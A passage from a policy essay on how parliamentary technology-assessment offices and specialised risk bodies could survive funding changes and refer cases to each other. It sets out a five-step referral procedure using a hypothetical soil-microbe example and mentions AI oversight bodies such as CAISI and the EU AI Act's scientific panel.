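A specialised body may also survive by changing its purpose. The US government created an AI Safety Institute in 2023. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the next administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which officials described as a shift towards innovation and standards. The renamed body still tests models, but an institute that had been assessing the risk of extinction might have kept its staff and budget through such a change and stopped assessing that risk.

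An office is less likely to close suddenly if it has several funders with different interests and budgets that run for more than a year. In Germany, ITAS runs TAB for the Bundestag, so if the Bundestag ended TAB, many of the people who know the subject would still have an employer. Any office should also deposit its reports and data somewhere else. In 2001, Congress could use the OTA's earlier work on anthrax only because copies had survived the office's closure, and no staff remained to update them.

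### Referring a case and getting an answer back

No single design deals with all the objections. A general office has legislators' attention but too little time, while a specialised body has the time but may have no readers in parliament. The two could divide the work if they agreed on how to refer cases to each other.

Take the soil microbe from the screening example, with its warning about wet clay. The referral might go as follows:

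1. The assessment office sends the specialised body a short file with its screening answers, the test results and the warning that survived. It adds a precise question, such as whether the microbe could spread between fields, and the date when parliament will vote on field trials.
2. Within two weeks, the specialised body accepts the case, asks for more evidence or declines. If it declines, it gives a reason that the office can publish.
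3. It sends an interim answer before the vote, even if that answer is only a list of what nobody knows yet.
4. It returns the full analysis in two versions, one for publication and one for the few people who need the dangerous details.
5. The office turns the public version into a briefing that sets the danger beside jobs, costs and the benefit of cleaning up the solvent. The minister responsible replies in writing within 60 days, or the office reports that no reply came.

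Most existing arrangements don't include a reply from the minister. Parliament can require one without giving unelected experts any power over the decision, because the minister can reject the advice and only has to explain why. The date of the vote matters too, because without it specialists could spend two years carefully assessing a microbe that parliament had approved in the first month.

Parts of such a system already exist in law or in draft legislation. Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office when it suspects a model poses a serious risk across Europe, and the office can then use its legal powers to investigate. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science adviser as a central point of contact for Congress. Either the adviser or the deputy would come from GAO's unit, so that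 person should know which questions the unit can answer.

The commission's other draft would let any member ask GAO's unit to appraise a technology assessment that the executive sends to Congress. A member could presumably use this to have the AI part of the ten-year catastrophe report checked. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. The caucus could ask for urgent help, but its members are busy politicians, so it would be a poor place to keep technical records.

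The number of referrals should be manageable. With the invented figures from the screening example, an office that used two people and a second check would refer about 2.6 technologies a year. If all thirteen full members of the European network (EPTA) did the same, a shared body would receive about 34 referrals a year. Many would be duplicates, since offices in Berlin, London and The Hague tend to look at the same technologies at about the same time. If three offices referred each technology, the body would have 11 or 12 a year to analyse. It would also have several paying clients, so it could keep operating if one left.

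A referral can fail without anyone noticing if the office sends away an awkward subject and never mentions it again, while the specialised body assumes that somebody in parliament is following it. A public list of open referrals, with dates, would make this less likely. If the two bodies disagree, for example because the specialists conclude that the microbe is safe but the office's own reviewers still doubt the tests on clay, the briefing should report both views and describe the experiment that could settle the matter. The office should also keep a complete copy of every file so that it can send the case elsewhere if the specialised body loses its funding halfway through.
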